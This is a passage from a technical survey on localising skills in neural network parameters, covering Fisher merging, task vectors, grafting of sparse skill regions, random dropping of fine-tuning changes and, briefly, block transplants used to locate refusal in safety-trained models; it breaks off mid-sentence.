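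Restoring parameters after the network has forgotten is a more direct intervention. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on two tasks in sequence, then reset blocks of layers to their values from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the earliest layers. This shows where the damaging changes were, but not every layer the first task depended on. The early layers had hardly changed, so resetting them could make little difference, however much the first task depended on them.

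Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC reduced forgetting mainly by stabilising the later layers. But weight orthogonalisation, a different method, can prevent forgetting while allowing arbitrarily large changes in those layers, so keeping them stable is not necessary to preserve the old task.

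## Fisher-weighted averaging of fine-tuned models

Elastic weight consolidation uses Fisher values to preserve an old task while a network learns a new one. Matena and Raffel used them to combine models that have already finished training. Their method, Fisher merging, averages the models parameter by parameter and weights each model by its Fisher value for that parameter. A model therefore counts for more where its predictions are more sensitive to the parameter. The merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the originals. The average depends only on the ratios between different models' Fisher values for the same parameter, so a good merge is not evidence that the parameters with the highest Fisher values within a model hold its skills.

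### The point of highest joint probability

Suppose there are $M$ models with trained parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. Fisher merging looks for the single setting $\theta$ that is most probable under all the models' posteriors together. Matena and Raffel approximate each posterior with the same diagonal Gaussian as in elastic weight consolidation. They also give each model a weight $\lambda_i$, and these weights add up to 1. Leaving out constants, the quantity to maximise is

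$$-\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_jF_i^{(j)}\left(\theta^{(j)}-\theta_i^{(j)}\right)^2 ,$$

where $F_i^{(j)}$ is model $i$'s Fisher value for parameter $j$. With the diagonal approximation, each parameter has its own separate sum. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^{(j)}(\theta^{(j)}-\theta_i^{(j)})=0$, so the merged value is

$$\theta^{(j)}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^{(j)}\theta_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i\lambda_iF_i^{(j)}} .$$

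If all the Fisher values are equal and the models have equal weights, this is the plain average.

For example, suppose a parameter is 1 in model A and 3 in model B, with Fisher values of 9 and 1, and the models have equal weights. The merged value is $(9\times1+1\times3)/(9+1)=1.2$, while the plain average is 2. If both losses are quadratic, with curvatures equal to these Fisher values, Fisher merging raises A's loss by $\tfrac12\times9\times0.2^2=0.18$ and B's by $\tfrac12\times1\times1.8^2=1.62$. The plain average raises them by 4.5 and 0.5. Fisher merging therefore raises B's loss more than plain averaging does, but reduces the total increase from 5 to 1.8.

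### A common starting point

A Fisher value describes a model's sensitivity near its own trained parameters, but merging moves the parameters away from that point. *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026) derives Fisher merging as a local quadratic approximation to an average that uses the Fisher-Rao distance and is too hard to compute. The approximation can become inaccurate when the models are far apart, so Matena and Raffel merge only models that started from the same initial parameters.

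Models with different starting points may also have their hidden units in a different order. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Its output is $\max(x,0)-\max(-x,0)=x$. A network with the same two units in the opposite order computes the same function, but averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network always outputs 0. Fisher weights don't help, because all the Fisher values are equal if positive and negative inputs are equally common. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, aligns the units of such networks before averaging them. The same problem affects localisation, since a list of important weights from one network may identify the wrong weights in another network that computes the same function.

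The formula also becomes unreliable when every model's Fisher value for a parameter is close to zero. If the values are $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-13}$, one model gets ten times the weight of the other because of a difference that may be numerical error. Matena and Raffel then fall back on the parameter's value from a chosen target model. They report that the choice of fallback had little effect, probably because such parameters are unimportant. But the fallbacks they considered were all trained values or averages of trained values, so this result does not show that the network could work without the parameters.

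### Fisher merging compared with plain averaging

Matena and Raffel first merged groups of five copies of BERT, an early language model, that had been fine-tuned on the same task. Fisher merging was more accurate than plain averaging on all three tasks they tried. It did about as well as averaging the five models' predictions, which takes five times as much computation. They also merged an image classifier with fine-tuned versions of itself. At the setting that worked best on unfamiliar kinds of images, Fisher merging was about 1 point more accurate than plain averaging on the original kind.

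They then tested whether merging could transfer skills between tasks. They merged models trained on RTE, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with models trained on other language tasks. In a separate experiment, they merged models for three scientific text tasks with a model trained further on text from the same field. The table gives the average scores and standard deviations.

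| Target task | Unmerged | Plain average | Fisher merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, merged with MNLI | 63.7 | 72.2 ± 4.0 | 73.2 ± 5.1 |
| RTE, merged with QNLI | 63.7 | 66.8 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.6 |
| RTE, merged with QQP | 63.7 | 65.1 ± 1.7 | 65.8 ± 2.3 |
| ChemProt | 82.7 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 83.1 ± 0.4 |
| ACL-ARC | 70.5 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 73.2 ± 1.7 |
| SciERC | 81.0 | 81.7 ± 0.5 | 81.3 ± 0.5 |

Merging with MNLI improved RTE by almost 10 points, but only 1 point of this came from the Fisher weights. Both tasks involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that merged models keep their skills most reliably when the tasks are related. In the other rows, Fisher merging was sometimes slightly better than plain averaging and sometimes slightly worse.

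Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, ran a similar RTE experiment and found no advantage for Fisher merging over plain averaging. Their unmerged model scored 75.5. When they merged fully fine-tuned models, plain averaging scored 78.3 with either MNLI or QQP, while Fisher merging scored 76.2 with MNLI and 75.1 with QQP. With QNLI, both methods scored 75.1.

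### Labels, examples and interactions

Matena and Raffel defined their averaging weights with the true Fisher, which uses labels drawn from the model. Tam and colleagues compared it with the empirical Fisher by merging versions of the language model T5-Large, each fine-tuned on one of eight datasets. They fine-tuned either all the parameters or only the small vectors that a method called (IA)³ adds to the network to rescale its activations. They also tried matrices that include interactions between parameters in the same layer, which they approximated with K-FAC for full fine-tuning. The table gives the merged models' average accuracy.

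| Labels and examples | Diagonal, all weights | Diagonal, (IA)³ | Interactions, all weights | Interactions, (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher, training examples | 57.7 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 67.1 |
| Empirical Fisher, validation examples | 63.8 | 59.1 | 76.1 | 68.8 |
| True Fisher, training examples | 56.6 | 59.6 | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| True Fisher, validation examples | 62.8 | 61.4 | 74.5 | 69.6 |

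Tam and colleagues chose the empirical Fisher because it worked better overall and took less computation. With the diagonal approximation, it was about 1 point better for full fine-tuning but about 2 points worse for (IA)³. The empirical Fisher is generally the poorer estimate of curvature, so its success in full fine-tuning suggests that merging accuracy is not a good measure of how well a score estimates sensitivity.

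Including interactions made a much larger difference, but the better matrix may not explain all of it. Tam and colleagues could not solve for these merged models directly, so they started from another merged model and improved it in at most 100 steps. When they allowed up to 5,000 steps, accuracy sometimes fell sharply, which they suspect was due to numerical instability. Whatever the cause, the accurate merged models were not necessarily at the point of highest joint probability.

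Li and colleagues merged T5 models fine-tuned on the same eight datasets. They compared the empirical Fisher with the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, which they also tried in elastic weight consolidation. This average is a cruder measure, because it squares the mean gradient of each batch and includes gradients from earlier parameter values. It nevertheless produced a better merged model on average:

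| Dataset | Plain average | Empirical Fisher | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiQA | 27.6 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| QASC | 77.1 | 73.7 | 85.9 |
| Cosmos QA | 39.4 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| ROPES | 45.1 | 12.6 | 36.1 |
| Average of all eight | 48.5 | 53.6 | 58.0 |

The models in this comparison came from the end of training. When Li and colleagues instead used the version of each model that was most accurate on its own task, the order reversed, and the empirical Fisher reached 59.0 while the running average reached 55.1. They attribute the differences to the instability of merging and do not claim that either score is better. Results for single tasks were even less stable: on WikiQA, changing the versions raised the running average's accuracy from 58.1 to 92.5.

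### Comparisons with task vectors

Several newer methods use task vectors, which are the changes that fine-tuning made to each parameter. Task arithmetic adds up the models' task vectors, multiplies the sum by one number chosen on validation data, and adds the result to the pre-trained model, without measuring any parameter's importance. TIES-Merging also drops the smallest changes and, where the remaining changes have different signs, keeps only those with the dominant sign. RegMean instead merges one layer at a time, choosing weights that keep the merged layer's outputs close to those of the original models. It uses interactions between the layer's inputs but no labels or gradients.

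Tam and colleagues compared these methods on two groups of language tasks and with two sizes of image model. The table gives the average accuracy across tasks after full fine-tuning.

| Method | Eight language tasks | Seven language tasks | Smaller image model | Larger image model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 56.4 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 79.5 |
| Diagonal Fisher | 57.7 | 64.0 | 66.3 | 82.5 |
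| Task arithmetic | 63.8 | 71.9 | 70.1 | 84.4 |
| TIES-Merging | 62.8 | 69.6 | 73.6 | 85.9 |
| RegMean | 69.1 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 89.6 |
| Separate models | 80.7 | 85.9 | 90.5 | 94.2 |

Fisher merging was better than plain averaging in all four comparisons but worse than every later method. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) reports a similar order on seven language tasks, with average scores of 56.1 for plain averaging, 58.7 for Fisher merging and 69.7 for task arithmetic. On one of the tasks, MRPC, Fisher merging scored lower than plain averaging (39.5 versus 51.0).

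Results on larger models are no more favourable to Fisher merging. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) merged Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned separately for mathematics, coding, safety, following instructions and multilingual understanding. Fisher merging was among the weaker of the eight methods in most cases, and they suggest the diagonal approximation may be the reason. The most consistent method copied only selected regions of each fine-tuned model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged versions of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Task arithmetic improved steadily as the number of models grew, while TIES-Merging stayed close to the base model.

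The size of the combined change may also explain part of task arithmetic's advantage. Suppose five models each raise a parameter from 0 to 1. Any weighted average of the five values is 1, whatever the Fisher values are. Task arithmetic adds the changes before scaling them, so a multiplier of 0.4 gives 2. A multiplier of 0.2 would make it the same as plain averaging. In *MergeBench*, task arithmetic had a multiplier tuned on validation data and Fisher merging did not. Fisher merging's lower score therefore does not show that the Fisher values contained no useful information. Comparing Fisher merging with plain averaging is a better test, because both methods average the same values.

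Li and colleagues also tested a method by Daheim and colleagues that uses Fisher values to weight the parameter changes made by fine-tuning instead of the parameter values. Its mean accuracy on five text-classification datasets was 93.99 per cent, compared with 93.88 per cent for plain averaging. Importance weighting can have little effect when plain averaging already works well.

### Sensitive parameters that fine-tuning did not change

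Fisher merging uses only the parameter and Fisher values from the end of fine-tuning, so it does not distinguish a value learned during fine-tuning from one already in the pre-trained model. Suppose a parameter has a pre-trained value of 1. Fine-tuning on mathematics raises it to 2, where its Fisher value is 1. Fine-tuning on coding leaves it at 1, where its Fisher value is 9. With equal model weights, the merged value is 1.1, which removes nine tenths of the change made for mathematics.

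This may be a good compromise if coding needs the parameter to stay near 1, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning on coding stored anything there. The parameter might help the model read numbers or match brackets, and the pre-trained model may have been just as sensitive to it.

The error can grow with the number of models. If four models had left the parameter at 1, each with a Fisher value of 9, the merged value would be about 1.03. The formula treats their agreement as four separate pieces of evidence, although all four inherited the value from the same pre-trained model. *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026) criticises Fisher merging for assuming this independence.

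To find what fine-tuning added, a score has to include the change. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, use

$$s_j=\tfrac12F_{jj}\left(\theta^{(j)}-\theta_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ contains the pre-trained values. This is the Optimal Brain Damage score with Fisher information as the curvature and the pre-trained value as the reference instead of zero. It estimates how much the loss would rise if one reset the parameter to its pre-trained value. Three hypothetical parameters show how the rankings can differ:

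| Parameter | Fisher value | Change in fine-tuning | Estimated rise in loss if reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited and sensitive | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Changed and sensitive | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changed but insensitive | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |

The combined score ranks highest the parameter whose change affects the loss. Fisher value alone would put the inherited parameter first, and size of change alone would put the insensitive one first. The combined score still has the weaknesses of other diagonal scores.

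Mahdavinia and colleagues applied this score to versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using the optimiser's running average instead of Fisher information. They reset the parameters with the lowest scores to their pre-trained values, then took a curvature-weighted average of the models. They attribute the largest gains to the resetting step.

### What a successful merge could show

Multiplying all the models' Fisher values for a parameter by the same number does not change the result of Fisher merging. For example, if one parameter has Fisher values of 9 and 1 in two models, and another has values of 0.009 and 0.001, Fisher merging weights the models 9 to 1 for both parameters. In a map of either model, however, the first parameter would rank a thousand times higher than the second. Using a different multiplier for each parameter could therefore change the ranking of parameters within each model without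 changing the merged network.

Li and colleagues concluded from their merging results that the empirical Fisher and the running average both give reliable estimates of parameter importance. The merge does not depend on how parameters rank within a model, so the results do not support this conclusion for those rankings. Their pruning experiment is better evidence, because pruning removes the lowest-ranked weights. After they removed 75 per cent of an image classifier's weights, its accuracy was 64.8 per cent when the Fisher-based score determined which weights to remove and 58.8 per cent when the weights were chosen at random.

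The ratio between two models' sensitivities to a parameter could be more useful for localisation than either model's sensitivity alone. If the mathematics model is nine times as sensitive to a parameter as the coding model, that parameter is a reasonable candidate for being specific to mathematics. Merging tests whether such ratios help to resolve conflicts between models. But a helpful ratio need not identify the parameters that implement a task, because it can also depend on how confident the models are. For example, if two versions of the earlier one-weight classifier gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99, the less confident version would get about 90 per cent of the weight in the merge.

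The model weights $\lambda_i$ can correct this if one model's Fisher values are higher by the same factor for every parameter. Fisher merging would then be an ordinary weighted average, with the same proportions for every parameter, and the Fisher values would add no information about location.

Large fine-tuned models may be fairly close to this case. Mahdavinia and colleagues fine-tuned models separately for different skills and found very similar patterns of curvature in them. They suggest that this similarity is why plain averaging works so well. The curvature of a model fine-tuned for mathematics would then look much like that of one fine-tuned for coding, and would mostly show which parameters the shared pre-trained network is sensitive to.

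*Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) decides how cautiously to merge each layer using Fisher-based scores computed on random sequences of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads. Its justification is that Fisher information equals the expected Hessian near a minimum, but that argument does not cover random text, which comes from neither the training data nor the model's predictions. The scores might still help by identifying layers that are easily damaged, but they could not show where reasoning is located, because random text contains no reasoning problems.

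## Sparse skill regions in fine-tuned language models

Panigrahi and colleagues searched fine-tuned language models for small sets of parameters that are enough to produce a skill, rather than scoring each parameter separately. When they copied the fine-tuned values of a few thousand parameters into the pre-trained model, it could do the task almost as well as the fully fine-tuned model. This result is more direct evidence than a high Fisher value, because it measures what the network can do with only those changes. But it shows only that the set is sufficient, and other experiments suggest that very different sets can be sufficient too.

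### Grafting

Panigrahi and colleagues call this copying step grafting. It is a test of sufficiency with the pre-trained parameters, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, as the reference values. If $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ contains the fine-tuned parameters and the mask $\gamma$ selects the region, the grafted model is

$$\bar\theta(\gamma)=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}}=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\gamma\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

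Grafting applies the fine-tuning change to only a chosen set of the pre-trained model's parameters. If the grafted model performs nearly as well as the fine-tuned one, those parameters are a skill region.

### How the mask is learned

Panigrahi and colleagues look for the mask with at most $s$ ones that gives the grafted model the lowest task loss. There are too many masks to try them all, so they use gradient descent.

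1. They start from a base mask, $\gamma_{\text{base}}$, which selects the parameters that fine-tuning moved furthest.
2. They give each parameter an adjustable number $S_j$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(S_j)=1/(1+e^{-S_j})$, turns it into a value between 0 and 1.
3. They define the mask as $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{base}}\odot(1-\sigma(S))+(1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S)$. A parameter keeps its base setting if $\sigma(S_j)$ is near 0 and switches to the opposite setting if it is near 1.
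4. They start with every $\sigma(S_j)$ near 0 and take 100 gradient steps on the task loss. These steps change $S$ but leave the pre-trained and fine-tuned values alone. Taking so few steps keeps the mask close to the base mask.

The mask comes from the task loss, without second derivatives or Fisher values. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to $\gamma_j$ is $g_j\Delta_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope with respect to parameter $j$ in the grafted model and $\Delta_j$ is the change in that parameter during fine-tuning. This product resembles the linear pruning score $|g_q\theta_q|$, but it keeps the sign and uses the fine-tuning change instead of the whole weight.

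For example, suppose fine-tuning changed three parameters by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the slopes of the loss with respect to them in the grafted model are −3, 1 and −0.1. Copying each fine-tuned value would change the loss by about −0.3, 0.2 and −0.05. The search would favour the first parameter, although a ranking by size of change would put it last.

### Results on RoBERTa

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on 13 tasks. Some tasks involve classifying a single sentence, for example as positive or negative, and others involve comparing two sentences, for example to decide whether one follows from the other. Each skill region contained at most 0.01 per cent of the parameters, or fewer than 8,500.

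The table gives the average accuracy and calibration error, both in per cent. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Examples per class | Type of task | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, grafted | Calibration error, fine-tuned | Calibration error, grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Single sentence | 89.1 | 87.7 | 11.0 | 7.2 |
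| 64 | Two sentences | 73.3 | 70.6 | 25.3 | 17.5 |
| 4,096 | Single sentence | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4,096 | Two sentences | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

With 4,096 examples per class, every grafted model kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With 64 examples per class, three of the 13 kept only 93 or 94 per cent. GPT-2 needed larger regions, of up to 0.05 per cent of its parameters.

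The 95 per cent figure overstates the region's effect, because it includes accuracy that the model had without the region. On QNLI, in which the model decides whether a passage answers a question, grafting a random region of the same size gave 50.7 per cent accuracy, about the same as guessing. The learned region gave 84.7 per cent and full fine-tuning 88.0, so the learned region recovered about 91 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the random region. On QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, it recovered 88 per cent of that improvement.

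On two-sentence tasks, the grafted models gave a different answer from the fine-tuned ones about one time in nine. They were also less overconfident, and some did much better on unfamiliar data. The model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1 per cent on SNLI, a related task with different kinds of sentences, while its grafted version scored 80.1. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the region captures the core of the skill and leaves out quirks of the training data. If so, the changes outside the region affected the fine-tuned model's behaviour even though they weren't needed for the task.

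### Large changes and high Fisher values

Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted the parameters that had moved furthest during fine-tuning. When the regions were small, these parameters performed much worse than the learned regions. The parameters that changed most are therefore a useful place to start the search, but a large change is not a reliable sign that the task needs it.

Panigrahi and colleagues made a similar comparison with Fisher information, using the FISH Mask method from *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021). The mask selects the parameters with the highest Fisher values in the pre-trained model, measured on data for the new task. The table shows the results of using this mask to choose which fine-tuned values to graft. SST-2 involves classifying film reviews by sentiment, and AG News involves classifying news articles by topic. The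 scores are accuracies, except for QQP, which uses the F1 score.

| Task | Fully fine-tuned | Learned region, 0.01% | High Fisher, 0.01% | High Fisher, 1% | Random, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 91.6 | 77.8 |
| AG News | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| QNLI | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| QQP | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 51.6 |

High-Fisher regions did better than random ones on every task, so the pre-trained model's sensitivity contains some information about which changes matter. But they did much worse than learned regions on three of the four tasks, and some of their results on AG News and QNLI varied a lot between training samples.

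Apart from a small core of parameters, the learned and high-Fisher regions had little in common. When each region held 0.01 per cent of the model's parameters, the parameters they shared made up 8 to 11 per cent of the two regions combined, far more than the roughly 0.005 per cent expected by chance. When each held 1 per cent, the overlap was only 1 to 2 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent by chance.

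This comparison is somewhat unfair to curvature scores, because a Fisher value from before fine-tuning cannot reflect how far each parameter later moved. It would be better to compare the learned mask with the score that Mahdavinia and colleagues used for merging, which multiplies curvature by the squared change in each parameter.

### Why setting the other parameters to zero fails

Panigrahi and colleagues also looked for regions that would work with every other parameter set to zero, as in pruning. They found none that worked without retraining, even when the region contained 90 per cent of the parameters.

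The main reason is that fine-tuning makes small changes to a network that already has most of the abilities it needs. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that fine-tuning usually changed a weight by less than 0.002. Suppose it raises a weight from 0.05 to 0.052. Resetting the weight to its pre-trained value moves it by 0.002. Zeroing it moves it 26 times as far, which adds 676 times as much to the loss under the quadratic approximation. Zeroing also removes the knowledge of language gained in pre-training, which the grafted region depends on but does not contain.

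Yu and colleagues removed a random 10 per cent of all the weights in WizardMath-13B, a model fine-tuned for mathematics, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 64.2 to 0.4 per cent. This shows that the skill depends on the pre-trained weights. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities that the pre-trained model already had, but the result would be the same if fine-tuning had added a new skill that needed skills the model already had.

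In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) removed the 10 per cent of weights with the lowest Fisher values from several pre-trained image and language models, and the models kept their accuracy. Panigrahi and colleagues, by contrast, normally started their searches from the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most. If they did so in this case, the first parameters set to zero would have been those it had changed least, which may include some that the pre-trained network relied on most. Their result therefore rules out only the regions they found, not every region of that size.

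### Dependence on the optimiser

Panigrahi and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its slope, for their main results. When they fine-tuned models on single tasks with AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, they found no sparse region that performed well, although the fine-tuned models were about equally accurate with either optimiser. Adding a small penalty on the total distance that parameters moved allowed them to find sparse regions again.

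A likely explanation is that AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients. If two parameters have gradients of 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the first a hundred times as far, while AdamW moves both about equally. Fine-tuning with AdamW then makes small changes to many parameters, so no small set contains enough of the total change. The penalty counteracts this by discouraging changes to parameters that contribute little.

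Whether a model has a sparse skill region therefore depends partly on how it was trained. Two models can do a task equally well even when only one of them has such a region. If a researcher adds the penalty to find a region, the result describes the penalised model, not the one that ordinary training would have produced.

The one exception was a model trained on eight datasets at once with AdamW, in which Panigrahi and colleagues found sparse regions for the separate tasks without using any penalty. They speculate that training a model to do well on several tasks tends to keep its skills separate, but they did not test this. The finding also leaves open how often sparse regions occur in models trained in the usual way.

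### Overlap between tasks

In the SGD-trained version of the eight-dataset model, the regions for different tasks also had little overlap. Regions for similar tasks, such as two sentiment tasks, overlapped slightly more. Panigrahi and colleagues then grafted each task's region and measured the improvement on the other tasks. A region mostly helped its own task and a few related ones, but the benefit was not always mutual. For example, the region for MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, helped with QQP, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC.

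Grafting the regions for a group of tasks together preserved about 70 per cent of the gains on those tasks and produced little gain on unrelated ones. These results show that a region can supply one skill without supplying the others, but establishing specificity would require ablating the region in the fine-tuned model.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, adapted the search for merging models. They dropped the base mask and minimised

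$$L\big(\theta_{\text{pre}}+\sigma(S)\odot(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})\big)+\lambda\sum_j\sigma(S_j),$$

where the second term penalises large regions. At the end, they rounded each $\sigma(S_j)$ to 0 or 1. Using only 64 examples per class for the search, they found regions with 1 per cent of the parameters that recovered about 99 per cent of the fine-tuned performance on 12 language tasks. At small sizes, these regions worked much better than random ones or those containing the largest changes.

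For most pairs of tasks, the parameters in both regions made up less than 5 per cent of those in at least one. Four sentiment tasks had overlaps of more than 10 per cent, and fine-tuning had changed the shared parameters in almost the same direction for all four. Even an overlap of 5 per cent is ten times the roughly 0.5 per cent that chance would produce for regions of this size. Many regions contained an unusually large share of the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale and shift the signals between layers. Regions that contain a large share of the same few parameters will overlap more than random ones even if the tasks have no skill in common.

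To merge the models, He and colleagues added all the selected changes to the pre-trained model and averaged them where regions overlapped. The merged model's average score was 75.9, compared with 56.3 for plain averaging and 81.1 for separate models. As with task arithmetic, part of this gain comes from scale, because stitching keeps most of the changes at full size. When He and colleagues selected the 5 per cent of parameters that had changed most, with no search, the merged model still scored 73.4, so most of the benefit on these tasks did not depend on finding the learned regions.

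### Training the most and the least sensitive parameters

A model can learn a task well by changing only some of its parameters, even if ordinary fine-tuning would store the task in others. Panigrahi and colleagues showed this with biases. A model fine-tuned only through its biases did about as well as a fully fine-tuned one. But when they grafted only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, the skill did not transfer, because full fine-tuning had made the important changes in other parameters.

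The same distinction applies to methods that use Fisher information to choose which parameters to train. In one such method, the FISH Mask, Sung and colleagues computed the Fisher values before fine-tuning and then trained only the parameters with the highest values. Training 0.5 per cent of BERT-large's parameters this way gave an average score of 82.6 on a set of language tasks, compared with 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for training a random 0.5 per cent.

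This shows that high-Fisher parameters are good ones to train, but it is weak evidence about where a skill lies. For tasks that needed a new output layer, Sung and colleagues computed the scores with random values in that layer, so the model could not yet do the task. They found that 32 examples were enough to choose a good mask and that the true and empirical Fisher worked equally well. Both results suggest that training does not require a very precise ranking of the parameters.

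Iurada and colleagues' method, TaLoS, instead updates only the parameters with the lowest Fisher values and freezes 90 to 99 per cent of the network. They wanted to produce changes that can be added to other models' changes without interfering with them. If a parameter barely affects the output on any task, changing it should do little harm to the other tasks.

To check this, they identified the least sensitive parameters with data from one task, removed them from the pre-trained model and tested it on other tasks. Accuracy held up whichever task they used to choose the parameters. They concluded that the least sensitive parameters are the same across tasks. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, since two different sets of parameters could both be safe to remove.

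Iurada and colleagues then fine-tuned a small image model separately on several tasks and added up the changes. The combined model averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy with TaLoS and 71.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. They also subtracted changes to make a model forget a task. Its accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 11.0 per cent with TaLoS and 24.0 per cent with full fine-tuning, while its accuracy on a control task was about the same with both methods.

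The advantage in combining tasks came with lower accuracy on individual tasks. Iurada and colleagues also reported each combined model's accuracy as a share of what the separate models achieved. Calculating back from those shares gives the separate models an accuracy of about 88 per cent with TaLoS and 93 per cent with full fine-tuning. Training only the low-Fisher parameters therefore worked fairly well, but not quite as well as training the whole network.

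Both methods work, although they select parameters from opposite ends of the same ranking. The experiments used different models and had different goals, so they do not show which end is better for learning. However, they show that a network can learn a skill in either the sensitive parameters or the insensitive ones if training forces it to, so a researcher cannot infer from successful training where the skill "belongs".

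### Random subsets of the fine-tuning change

Yu and colleagues provide the clearest challenge to the idea that a skill has one location. Their DARE method resets a random share $p$ of the parameters to their pre-trained values and multiplies the remaining fine-tuning changes by $1/(1-p)$. With $p=0.9$, one parameter in ten keeps its change, at ten times the original size. This usually had little effect on performance. The mathematics model WizardMath-70B still worked well with 99 per cent of the changes removed, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

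The method works because each layer adds up many small contributions. Suppose the inputs to a unit are $x_j$ and fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta_j$, so the unit's total input changes by $\sum_j\Delta_jx_j$. Under DARE, each term becomes zero with probability $p$ and grows by a factor of $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. Its average is

$$p\times0+(1-p)\times\frac{\Delta_jx_j}{1-p}=\Delta_jx_j ,$$

so the average total is unchanged. The total still varies from one random selection to another. If there are $n$ equal contributions, the typical error as a share of the total is

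$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n}} .$$

With $p=0.99$, the relative error is about 100 per cent for 100 inputs but 10 per cent for 10,000. It would be larger if the contributions had opposite signs. The formula is consistent with the finding that larger models, which have wider layers, can tolerate losing more of the change.

Without the multiplication, dropping even 30 or 40 per cent of the changes clearly reduced performance. Keeping the largest changes instead of random ones gave worse results in most cases, especially at high $p$, because the many small changes also contributed. Multiplying the largest changes made the results worse still. When Yu and colleagues kept only the largest 30 per cent of the changes in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy was 46.7 per cent without the multiplication and 0.4 per cent with it. Unlike a random sample, the largest changes don't represent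 the whole change, so enlarging them overshoots.

If a random tenth is enough, a researcher could split the parameters at random into ten groups, and each group should be able to produce the skill when its changes are multiplied by ten, so no single group would be necessary. This argument applies only where DARE works, and DARE failed when the changes were large. For example, WizardCoder was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was itself trained from Llama 2. Yu and colleagues could drop most of WizardCoder's changes relative to Code Llama, but dropping 10 per cent of its changes relative to Llama 2 reduced its score on a coding test from 63.4 to zero. Whether the skill survives the loss of a random subset of changes therefore depends on which model the changes are measured from.

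DARE's results do not directly contradict those of Panigrahi and colleagues. The two methods test different kinds of sufficiency, since grafting keeps the trained values while DARE enlarges the changes it retains. The learned regions are also far smaller. Without enlarged changes, a random 1 per cent of the parameters left QNLI accuracy at 50.7 per cent, while a learned region of 0.01 per cent gave 84.7 per cent. The choice of parameters therefore matters much more when the region is tiny and the changes must keep their original size than when the region is larger and enlarging its changes can compensate for those left out.

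### Transplanting blocks to locate refusal

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, used a coarser version of grafting to study how language models refuse harmful requests. They took two pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to refuse, and copied whole groups of weights from the trained model into the base model. They tested the resulting models on harmful prompts that the trained model refused and the base model answered.

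On 100 such prompts, copying all the attention weights from a model called RealSafe-R1-7B led to 8 refusals, while copying the feed-forward weights led to 61. Attention weights control how a model combines information from different positions in a text, and feed-forward weights process each position separately. But the comparison did not adjust for the number of weights copied, and feed-forward layers in these models contain several times as many weights as attention layers.

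Zong and colleagues next divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. For each pair of models and each of three sets of prompts, they added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but the refusal counts were small. In one search, none of the eight blocks caused any refusals alone, so a tie-break based on other safe answers decided the choice. In another, five blocks tied. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals out of 100, and the next-best block produced 11.

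The blocks also interacted. For the larger test, the number of refusals rose as follows:

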